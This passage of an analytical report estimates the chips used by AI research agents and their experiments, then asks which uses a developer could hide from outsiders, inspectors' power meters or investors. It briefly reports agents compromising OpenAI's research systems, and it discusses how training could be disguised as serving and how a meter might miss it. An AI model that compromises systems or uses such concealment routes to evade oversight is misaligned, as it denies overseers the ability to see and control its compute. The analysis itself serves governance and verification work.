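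These figures are upper bounds on average use, because OpenAI values the tokens at the price a customer would pay. If half of that price is profit margin, as Epoch AI guesses, the estimate of 48,000 H100s falls to 24,000. The estimate could also be ten times too high, which would make the true number 4,800. Peak use could be higher than the average, since the work would need three times as many chips if it all took place within eight hours of the day.

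### An estimate from tokens

Another way to estimate the compute is to start from the number of agents and the speed at which they write. This calculation uses five assumptions:

- Each agent writes 35 tokens a second without pausing.
- Each request has 128,000 tokens of context.
- The model takes as much computing per token as Kimi K2.6.
- The chips process the whole context again for every 1,000 tokens an agent writes.
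- A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws 130 kilowatts.

Thirty thousand agents would then write 1.05 million tokens a second. In Epoch AI's model, one rack produces about 10,400 tokens a second at this context length, so the agents would need about 100 racks and 13 megawatts. That is equivalent to 18,000 H100s, or 1.5 per cent of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. A million agents would need about 3,400 racks and 440 megawatts, equivalent to 600,000 H100s, or a third of OpenAI's fleet at that time.

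The power assumption is the safest of the five. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the automation of AI research, gives 1,700 watts per Blackwell chip, including the chip's share of the data centre's other power use. That comes to 122 kilowatts for 72 chips. The table shows the effect of changing one of the other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Racks for 30,000 agents | Power | Racks for a million agents | Power |
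|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 13 MW | 3,400 | 440 MW |
| Context of 25,000 tokens | 8 | 1 MW | 280 | 36 MW |
| Context of 8,000 tokens | 3 | 0.3 MW | 84 | 11 MW |
| Chips reuse the cached context | 38 | 5 MW | 1,250 | 160 MW |
| Agents write a third of the time | 34 | 4 MW | 1,100 | 150 MW |
| Model takes four times as much chip time | 400 | 52 MW | 13,400 | 1,750 MW |

The estimate depends most on context length. Increasing it from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens multiplies the number of racks needed by 40. Coding agents' contexts can be much shorter or longer than 128,000 tokens, so the true average could be above or below the central assumption.

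The assumption about reprocessing the context is too pessimistic, because most of an agent's context is already in the cache. If the chips skipped all the repeated arithmetic, the limit would be how fast they could reread the cache. By Epoch AI's figures, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes about 4.5 gigabytes, and a rack can move about 173 terabytes a second in practice. After allowing for the model's weights and the delay at each step, a rack could run about 800 agents, each writing 35 tokens a second, compared with 300 in the central case.

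Anthropic's figures suggest that agents also spend much of their time waiting. Soni reports that the company screened more than a billion agent decisions in August. If 30,000 agents made those decisions, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. At 1,000 tokens per decision, an agent would average about 12 tokens a second, a third of the assumed rate. The saving in chips could be smaller than the table shows, because a waiting agent's cache still takes up memory unless the operator moves it elsewhere.

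Using a larger model, however, would raise the estimate. GPT-5.5 seems to take almost four times as much chip time per token as Kimi K2.6, and a developer is likely to use its best model for its own research. Screening the agents' actions would also add to the total. Dean assumes that a monitoring model takes a tenth as much compute to run as the models it checks, so checking every action would add about 10 per cent.

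### How many chips does one agent need?

The estimates from spending and from tokens describe very different numbers of agents, so they differ much more than they seem to. Dividing each estimate by the number of running agents makes them comparable. The Navier–Stokes effort and Anthropic's safety project provide two more figures.

| Basis | H100-equivalents per running agent |
|---|---|
| Token estimate, central case | 0.6 |
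| Navier–Stokes effort, counting only output tokens | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's safety project, including experiments | 6.4 |
| OpenAI researchers averaging $2,000 a day | 23 |

The last figure depends on the public price and the assumed average of $2,000, but not on how many researchers OpenAI has, because more researchers would also mean more agents.

Most of that $2,000 probably pays for the text the agents read. In 25 agent-hours at 35 tokens a second, they would write about 3.1 million tokens, which would cost $156 at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Unless they write much faster, reading must account for more than nine tenths of the bill. Most of what they read is probably repeated context, and the price of reading it from the cache may not match the chip time it takes. The estimate based on spending is therefore likely to be much too high.

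The token estimate is probably too low for a leading model. Multiplying it by four, to allow for a larger model, gives 2.4 H100-equivalents per agent. Dividing the spending figure by ten, in case the public price overstates chip use by that much, gives 2.3. Both adjustments are guesses, so the close match is partly luck. But around two is also consistent with the Navier–Stokes effort and is a reasonable estimate for agents that are writing most of the time.

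If each agent needs 2.4 H100-equivalents, 30,000 agents would use 72,000, about 6 per cent of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. A million agents would use 2.4 million, more than OpenAI's fleet at that time and about a third of the 7 million that analysts' forecasts imply OpenAI will have by the end of 2026. If each agent needs 6.4 instead, a million would use almost all of those 7 million.

A developer might also run out of people to supervise so many agents. If 2,000 research staff supervised a million agents, and each agent needed help only once a day, each person would get 500 requests a day. Agents will have to become much more independent before a developer has any reason to run a million of them.

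### Two estimates from 2025

Before either company published these figures, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval of 400,000 to 300 million. A digital worker is the amount of AI output that would replace one person's working day on tasks that AI can already do, so the estimate is not a count of running copies of a model.

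Epoch AI began by estimating that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It combined two calculations, one from the computing power of the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for inference and the other from the number of ChatGPT messages. It then had to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work, and again used two methods:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On this basis, OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers.
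- On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens. An eight-hour day then equals 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

The second method used task times from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Combining the two methods gave the median of 7 million.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total fleet at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the autumn of 2025, and later estimated 1.74 million for December. The two estimates are compatible, because OpenAI's power capacity tripled that year, which makes a rise of this size within a few months plausible.

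The number of tokens per working day looks too low for long tasks. In AISI's tests, 20 hours of expert work on a simulated network took at least 30 million tokens, or 12 million per eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would replace only 1.6 million people. That figure is probably too low, because AISI's low cost per token suggests that most of its tokens were text the models read, while Epoch AI tried to count the text models produced. Even so, 1.6 million is well within the original interval.

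In the AI 2027 forecast for AI research agents, Dean expected the leading company to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6 per cent of the company's computing power. The forecast's table gives a lower figure of 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens a second. In both versions, 6 per cent is about a million H100-equivalents, because Dean expected the company's fleet to be very large by then.

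Even the table's 430 tokens a second is 12 times the speed assumed in the token estimate above, and running copies faster reduces the total text that the same chips can produce. Dean calculates that 1,000 of the specialised chips he expected for 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster copies would together write only a fifteenth as much text. The forecast therefore depends on those specialised chips, and on the best model shrinking to a fifth of its size during 2027 while becoming far more capable. Dean also assumes an average context of 20,000 tokens. In Epoch AI's model, a rack produces 12 times as much text with contexts of 25,000 tokens as with contexts of 128,000, so agents with long contexts would need far more than 6 per cent of the fleet.

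So far, the forecast has been most accurate on hardware. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million. He also forecast that the leading company would have an average of 4 million during 2026. If OpenAI's fleet grows steadily from 1.74 million to 7 million over the year, its average will be close to that.

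Use of agents seems to lag behind the forecast. Dean expected the company to spend 4 per cent of its 2026 computing power on running research agents, which would be 160,000 H100-equivalents. The spending estimate for OpenAI in mid-August implies at most 48,000 H100-equivalents, or 90,000 with the higher average of $3,800. For the first quarter of 2027, Dean forecast 300,000 copies each writing 230 tokens a second, or 69 million tokens a second. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would write about one million tokens a second if none paused. OpenAI's median spending rose fortyfold, which suggests that use can grow fast, but it started from almost nothing.

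The forecast also assumed that agents would make AI research four times as fast in early 2027 and 2,000 times as fast by the end of that year. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and published a finding in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, so outsiders cannot fully check this figure. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace in 2025, when AI was already helping its researchers, whereas Dean's multiplier compares research with and without AI. Anthropic's speed-up on Dean's measure could therefore be somewhat more than twofold, if AI caused most of the acceleration.

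## How much compute do the agents' experiments take?

Automated AI research needs chips for the agents' experiments as well as for the agents, because testing an idea for a better AI model usually requires training one. By contrast, a computer can check a mathematical proof, and an attacker can try an exploit on a test machine, without training a model. In a campaign published in October 2026, the experiments cost ten times as much as the agents' inference.

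Some ideas take less compute to test. An engineer can test a faster way of running an existing model without training anything. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to speed up this kind of work more than the design of new model architectures, where checking a result takes a lot of compute.

### Two campaigns by research agents

In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 worked as a team for 104 hours, each with a server of eight H100-class GPUs. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion weights, and could use public data but not a stronger model as a teacher. The agents chose the data, wrote the training programs and decided what to try next,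 while the system ran their jobs and scored the results.

The team raised the model's average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, about the same as the 66.5 scored by the version that Qwen's developer had tuned to follow instructions. On a second set of tasks, which the agents didn't know existed, the team's model scored 48.2 and the developer's version scored 47.9. The developer's reasoning models still did better.

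The experiments used 3,086 GPU-hours, worth about $10,800 at $3.49 an hour. The agents' inference cost $1,074 at public prices, or 9 per cent of the combined total. OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025 could supply the whole campaign's compute in about 14 seconds, and one per cent of that fleet could run about 270 such teams of agents at once.

The agents' sessions spent 87 per cent of the time waiting for jobs to finish. A typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation 26 minutes, while a typical turn of agent work took four seconds. The GPUs were almost never idle waiting for the agents, so extra agents would have had few free chips for their experiments.

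The 9 per cent share depends partly on the decision to give each agent eight GPUs and on the public price of inference. If the agents actually used half the chip time that price would buy, their share of the compute was about 5 per cent, and if they used a tenth, it was about 1 per cent.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent far fewer chips and much more time. The agent spent ten weeks designing an image-recognition model, submitting about 150 jobs and using about 2,400 GPU-hours. It used an average of 1.4 GPUs, compared with more than seven per agent in the Athanor campaign. The cluster had a mixture of chips, so these are not H100-hours. Safdar and Saadeldin allowed only one experiment at a time so that the agent could tell which change had caused each result.

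Both campaigns made most of their progress early. The Athanor team reached a score of about 60 after spending $2,400, then spent about $8,000 more to gain the last six points. In the image-recognition study, one early idea produced roughly 80 per cent of the total improvement on a small benchmark.

### Why small campaigns may not carry over

These campaigns used small models. Training a model ten times as large on the same data takes roughly ten times as much computing, but an agent needs about the same reasoning to interpret the result. If every Athanor experiment had been ten times as large and the agents had done the same work, their share of the cost would have fallen from 9 per cent to 1 per cent.

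A developer could avoid large experiments if small ones reliably predicted what happens in large models. Whether they do is a key question in the debate over whether AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of innovations with larger effects at larger scales may account for much of the measured gain in training efficiency. Researchers who tested such an innovation only on a small model could wrongly discard it.

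The image-recognition study shows that a design can lose its advantage at a larger scale. The agent's model performed well for its size on small benchmarks, but on ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of images, it was behind the best existing designs, though still usable. The result comes from a single run in which the agent worked under an unusual restriction on the model's architecture.

The Athanor agents also had an easier task than researchers trying to advance the frontier. They were catching up with a model that already existed, and stronger models had helped generate much of the public data they used. Zhou and colleagues found that the agents mainly combined known methods. All four built on the same public dataset within the first hour and tried few alternatives afterwards. Ten thousand copies of one model might repeat one another's experiments even more often. *Efficiency vs Capability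 in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes such duplication in its model of AI research, so doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

There is little evidence about the split at leading developers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model, and 10 per cent to final training runs. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference.

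### Can more thinking replace experiments?

If a developer doubles its agents but not its experiment chips, the agents might choose experiments more carefully and learn more from each one. Or they might produce twice as many ideas that nobody can test. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research effort:

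F = [γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute for experiments, L is the thinking done by people or agents, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is above one, thinking and experiments are substitutes, and a developer can keep increasing research effort by adding agents alone. When σ is below one, they are complements, and the available compute caps research effort. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

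The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting level when compute stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity (σ) | 100 times as much thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.89 | 7 | about 325 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

An elasticity slightly below one therefore still allows large gains. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, equivalent to an elasticity of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same supply would only double research effort.

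Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If developers responded by buying so much more compute that pay became a smaller share of their research budgets, that would suggest compute can substitute for researchers.

When K is measured as raw computing power, the estimate is 2.58, which makes the inputs strong substitutes. But experiments tend to grow as a developer's models grow, so Whitfill and Wu also measured K as the number of near-frontier experiments a developer had enough compute to run. They calculated this by dividing its research compute by the compute it used to train its models. The estimate then drops to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would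 mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

The estimate based on raw compute is also sensitive to the data. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below one means the inputs are complements. The 0.89 estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so it is also consistent with a value of exactly one. The estimate based on frontier experiments stays well below one in all the checks, ranging from −0.77 to 0.13.

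The data are weak for both versions. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same in every year, which may partly explain why the version based on frontier experiments gives an answer near zero. The estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went on experiments implies that research compute was nine times training compute instead of a third of it. The two sources probably define training differently, but the gap shows how uncertain this input is.

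Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomising compute budgets, among other tests. Comparing the output of similar research teams given different numbers of chips would provide more direct evidence than a company's past spending.

Another objection is that better software reduces the computing that experiments need. If agents find a way to train a given model with half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Fixed hardware would then limit progress less than the formula implies. But the developer could not run more experiments if it used every saving to train larger models and its experiments had to grow in proportion.

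### Does more reasoning save experiments?

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly tested whether better thinking reduces the need for experiments. They gave AI models eight unpublished research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on a single H100 or 120 hours in total, and the model's reasoning did not count towards the 40 hours.

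At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human result became the standard. A model's compute multiplier is the expert's computing time divided by the model's when both reach the same score. A model with a multiplier of two needs half the expert's computing time on the same chip.

For Claude Opus 5.0, the multiplier rose with the amount of reasoning:

| Reasoning setting | Compute multiplier | 95 per cent interval |
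|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 |
| Maximum | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 |
| Maximum, with forced thinking | 2.11 | 1.47–2.96 |

With forced thinking, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It read more of the research literature, predicted results and set conditions for stopping a failing experiment. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.30 at its maximum setting without forced thinking.

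The intervals are wide because results vary greatly from task to task. In a direct comparison on six tasks, Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as efficient with forced thinking as at the ordinary maximum setting, and the total cost was 53 per cent higher. The interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so forced thinking may have no effect on efficiency.

With only one GPU, that extra thinking cost more than it saved. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and Jaffe and Sherburn put the cost of forced thinking with Opus 5.0 at 42 per cent more, or roughly $400. The ordinary maximum setting would then cost about $260, so forced thinking adds about $140. A multiplier of 1.38 saves about 11 of the 40 GPU-hours, worth $28 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. The thinking would pay for itself if each experiment used at least five times as many chips and the multiplier stayed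 the same. Developers running larger experiments would therefore have a reason to spend more on reasoning, which would partly offset the fall in the agents' share of the cost.

The multiplier may be lower in real research. The tasks came with a clear score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The test also didn't require the agents to choose which problems were worth studying, and none of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. Every run used one chip, so the results don't show how much compute better judgement would save on a large cluster running many experiments at once.

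With newer models, the best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. On these tasks, models' speed in reaching a human expert's level has improved much faster than their ability to surpass it.

These gains may be large enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the current effect at about 9 per cent, not counting gains from choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn find that choosing better experiments alone adds about 15 per cent per point to the effective compute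 for experiments. If AI ran the whole laboratory, that would be enough for self-sustaining progress over most of the range they consider. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would not be enough once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of the budget. These conclusions assume that gains on a single H100 carry over to frontier research.

### The total for 30,000 agents

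The earlier estimates for Anthropic's 30,000 agents ranged from 18,000 to 72,000 H100-equivalents, excluding experiments. Including experiments multiplies those figures by eleven if the agents' inference takes 9 per cent of the total, as in the Athanor campaign, and by two if it takes half.

Experiments could realistically take half the compute when each agent has only one GPU. In a version of TasteVal where Opus 4.8 designed the experiments and wrote the code, its inference cost $101 per run, and 40 hours on an H100 cost $100.

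| Agents' share of compute | Total H100-equivalents | Share of Anthropic's fleet, end of 2025 | Power at 1.3 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 36,000–144,000 | 3–12 per cent | 47–187 MW |
| 9 per cent | 200,000–800,000 | 17–67 per cent | 260–1,040 MW |

The lower end of the 9 per cent row is more plausible than the upper end. In the Athanor campaign, each agent used about 7.4 GPUs for experiments and at most 0.7 for its own inference, so 30,000 such agents would need about 245,000 H100s. The upper end assumes that agents spend most of their time writing, but in the Athanor campaign they spent most of it waiting. Even 245,000 may be too many for Anthropic's agents, because some of them do ordinary engineering that needs no training runs.

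If agents take half the compute, Anthropic could run all 30,000 agents and their experiments on its existing fleet, with no new building or power supply for outsiders to detect. Work that needs 200,000 H100-equivalents in total could also fit if Anthropic, like OpenAI, uses about half its chips for research and development, because it would take about a third of those chips. At 800,000, the work would need more than half the fleet, so Anthropic would have to take chips from its customers or add capacity that outsiders could see. A Chinese company with 400,000 H100-equivalents would face that choice at a much lower total, since even 200,000 would take half its fleet.

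The number of extra chips a developer needs also depends on whether agents take over existing experiments or run additional ones. Developers already use much of their computing power for experiments that their staff design. If agents take over those experiments, the developer needs extra chips only to run the agents themselves, equal to at most about 6 per cent of Anthropic's fleet in this example. If it wants agents to run ten times as many experiments of the same size, it needs ten times the experiment compute, unless better judgement or more efficient software reduces the compute needed for each result.

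## Which uses could be hidden inside commercial serving?

A large developer could search an operating system for flaws, answer a weapons laboratory's questions or work on a famous equation for four days without adding any chips. Whether anyone would notice depends on their access. Someone outside the building can estimate how many chips a developer has and how much power they draw, but can't tell what the chips are working on. The company that provides the model or rents out the chips knows its customers, and a model provider can often read what they ask. An auditor with access to the developer's records can see which jobs ran, for whom and for how long.

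An observer outside the building would not be able to tell any of the campaigns described so far from ordinary commercial serving, nor tens of thousands of research agents if they ran few experiments. The provider has a better chance of recognising such uses, but this helps only when the user is someone other than the provider.

### What each observer can see

The best figures available to outsiders are estimates of each developer's total computing power, such as Epoch AI's, which combine research, training and inference. The total for Anthropic is uncertain by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, so a secret project that used 100,000 of them would not be detectable from the estimate. Satellite images and grid data can make the total more accurate, but they cannot show which computing jobs the chips are running.

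The provider can be a model company or a cloud company. A model company, such as OpenAI, receives the user's text and returns the answer. A cloud company rents out chips, so it knows who rents them, how many and for how long, but it may not know what software the customer runs. When a developer uses its own model for its own purposes, no outside company handles the text, and each of its cloud companies sees only part of its activity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda, among others. None of these companies could tell what share of all Anthropic's chips was used for a given purpose.

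Anyone can download an openly released model such as Kimi K2.6 and run it on their own chips, so no model provider is involved and the developer receives no record of the use. If the user rents chips instead, the cloud company sees an ordinary rental. The OpenBSD search, for example, would have needed about 34 H100s for a week. The user gives up some capability, since open models did no better than older closed ones in AISI's network tests.

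| Who runs the use | Someone outside the building | Provider | Auditor with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, on its own model | Rough totals of chips and power | Cloud companies see how many chips the developer rents | Jobs, users, GPU-hours and stated purposes |
| A paying customer | Nothing that stands out | Account, token counts and usually the text | The same, if the provider kept it |
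| Anyone, on an open model | Chips and power, if the site is large | A cloud company sees a rental; on the user's own chips there is no provider | Nothing, unless the owner of the chips keeps records and opens them |

### A campaign that Anthropic recognised

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into only a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it investigated the accounts, closed them and warned affected organisations.

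The campaign used very little computing power. At its busiest, it sent several requests a second. If it sent five, each with 128,000 tokens of context and a 1,000-token answer, it would have needed about 33 Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's model, or 83 H100-equivalents. That is less than 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's estimated fleet. Programmers who run several coding agents at once can send requests just as fast, so counting tokens would not have distinguished the attackers from them. Anthropic worked out what the attackers were doing from the content of their requests.

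Content doesn't always reveal a customer's purpose so clearly. Security firms carry out authorised tests that look much like attacks, so a provider also has to judge whether the customer has permission. A question about how a metal ages could come from a weapons designer or from someone who maintains bridges. Under some contracts, the provider doesn't keep the customer's text. Anthropic caught this one campaign, but nobody outside the company can say how many similar ones it missed or fully check its account of the one it caught.

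Developers can screen their own agents in the same way. Soni reports that Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions its internal agents made in August 2026, or more than 20,000 actions in total. Such screening can catch an agent that does something the company doesn't want, but outsiders learn nothing from it about a project the company has approved, or about a government that runs a model on its own closed network, as the US weapons laboratories do.

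### What a power meter can detect

States that agreed to limit AI training might let an inspector attach a meter to a data centre's power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test whether an inspector could distinguish training from inference using the meter's readings.

In most large training runs, all the chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results. Their power use falls by about 30 per cent during each exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference for many users has no such shared cycle, because requests join and leave the batch at every step.

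The rhythm of a real training run is not perfectly steady. One slow chip holds up all the others, and heat or a congested network can change the pace for hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It works in three steps:

- It divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
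- In each piece, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
- It looks for a strong oscillation that continues from piece to piece and changes frequency only slowly. If the result exceeds a threshold, it reports training.

In each simulated data centre, one main job took 90 per cent of the peak power and several small training jobs took the rest. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that the method raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of the five-minute periods when the main job was inference. When the main job was training, the method detected it every time if the pace was fairly steady, and 96 per cent of the time if the pace varied widely. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of perfectly steady runs, but only 23 per cent of those whose pace varied moderately. All these rates assume the operator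 does not try to hide the training.

The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33 per cent with one reading a second, and to 32 per cent with averaging over a full second. An ordinary electricity meter that records consumption every quarter of an hour would miss the rhythm, so an outsider could not detect it from billing data.

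With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period, an innocent data centre would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. An inspector would therefore have to wait for repeated detections before accusing anyone.

No one has yet tested the method on a real data centre. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and had no real power readings to check it against. Some ordinary inference may be more regular than they assumed, which could cause false alarms. Servers that only process prompts can fall into a repeating cycle under a steady load, and so can large batches of evaluations. Even a single GPU's power management can produce an oscillation in the range the method searches. The method could also miss training, because batteries that smooth a data centre's demand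 for the grid might remove the rhythm before it reaches the meter. The inspector would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

Even a perfect meter of this kind would not show what inference is for. A model that looks for flaws in a web browser does the same kind of work as one that helps a programmer repair the browser. The difference is in the text, which nobody can recover from a building's total power use. A secret project's requests can also share a batch with those of hundreds of customers. The simulation counted a data centre as innocent if it ran only its declared inference, whatever the model was writing.

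### Training that is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. The model makes many attempts at tasks such as programming problems, and a program scores each attempt. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely, and the new version starts on the next set of tasks. Only adjusting the weights is training in the narrow sense. The attempts are inference, and the chips produce them in much the same way as they produce answers for customers.

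The attempts can take most of the chip time. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating it, but chips use their arithmetic capacity much less fully when they generate text. If they use it *e* times less efficiently, and the developer trains once on every token the model generates, then:

share of chip-hours spent on attempts = *e* ÷ (*e* + 3)

If generation were as efficient as training, generating the attempts would take a quarter of the chip-hours. It would take half if generation were a third as efficient, and 77 per cent if it were a tenth as efficient. The share is higher if the developer discards some attempts without training on them. These values of *e* are illustrative. The true value depends on the model, the length of the attempts and how well the developer fills each batch.

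Like other inference, writing attempts doesn't have to happen in the same building as the chips that adjust the weights. The chips that write attempts only need to send them back and receive new weights from time to time. The power readings of a site that only wrote attempts would probably look like those of a busy serving site. Kimpson and colleagues tested training in which all the chips work in step, and did not simulate this case. Their method would be more likely to detect the site where the weights change.

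A developer could therefore do much of the computing for a new model on machines that appear to be serving customers. Unlike the campaigns, this could use a large part of a fleet, so the total amount of computing would be harder to hide, even if its purpose were not obvious.

### Chips that changed jobs in a week

OpenAI has published an example of how quickly a developer can move chips between projects. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra to higher-security research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, according to OpenAI. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

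These percentages imply that the total number of GPUs fell by only about 2 per cent. If Astra-class models started with *A* GPUs and other models with *B*, then 0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*, and Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs before the restriction. Someone who could see the total but not the individual jobs would have had little reason to think anything had happened.

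The figures cover only the reinforcement learning jobs that OpenAI analysed, not its whole fleet. They don't prove that each freed chip went straight to another model, although OpenAI says researchers also described finding other uses for the computing power. Part of the rise may have been a recovery. On 20 July, after agents compromised its research systems, OpenAI had temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and other projects may still have been returning to normal in August.

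In this case the chips moved from one research project to another. Moving them from customers to research may be harder, because customers expect quick answers at all hours. But Anthropic's filing for its share offering describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. That suggests the company can move at least some chips from customers to research and back.

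### When would customers or investors notice?

A developer that wanted to avoid attention would take the chips from its own research rather than from serving customers. Tom's Hardware calculates from the filing that serving customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and training, research and internal use for at least 66 per cent. A project that needed 1 per cent of Anthropic's computing power would take about 1.5 per cent of what training, research and internal use consume, or 3.7 per cent of what serving customers consumes.

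Taking chips from customers would also cost more. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in those six months from $2.4 billion of serving costs, or almost $7 for every dollar spent on serving. If revenue fell in proportion, a project that took $100 million of computing power from customers would lose the company nearly $700 million in sales. The loss might be smaller, because the company could cut its free service or its least profitable customers first. But according to the filing, demand exceeds the available compute, so few chips would be spare at busy times.

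If a large amount of computing power were diverted, customers could notice tighter usage limits, slower answers or more frequent outages. They could not easily tell the cause, because the general shortage of computing power has the same effects. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview, quotes Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying that the company reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development even if this makes it harder to serve customers. If the quotation is accurate, ordinary research can also tighten customers' limits. A project that used only spare off-peak capacity would cause no delays.

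An AI company's accounts would reveal little about a campaign. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, it spends the $20,000 cost of the OpenBSD search in 16 seconds, and the $6.5 million estimated for the Navier–Stokes work in less than an hour and a half. A $200 million search of 10,000 codebases, spread over a year, would add half a per cent to its annual spending.

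Rapid growth helps to conceal larger projects. Spending that quadruples in a year grows by about 2.7 per cent a week, so a project that took 2.7 per cent of the fleet would set the developer's other work back only about a week. An outsider would have to know the expected growth very precisely to see the difference.

Automated AI research can need much more computing power. At $3.50 per GPU-hour, the 18,000 to 72,000 H100-equivalents estimated for 30,000 agents would cost between $140 million and $560 million a quarter, or 1 to 6 per cent of Anthropic's spending. If the agents also ran experiments, they could need 200,000 or more, costing at least $1.5 billion a quarter. Investors would see a sum that large, but it would appear as research and development, where they already expect most of the money to go.

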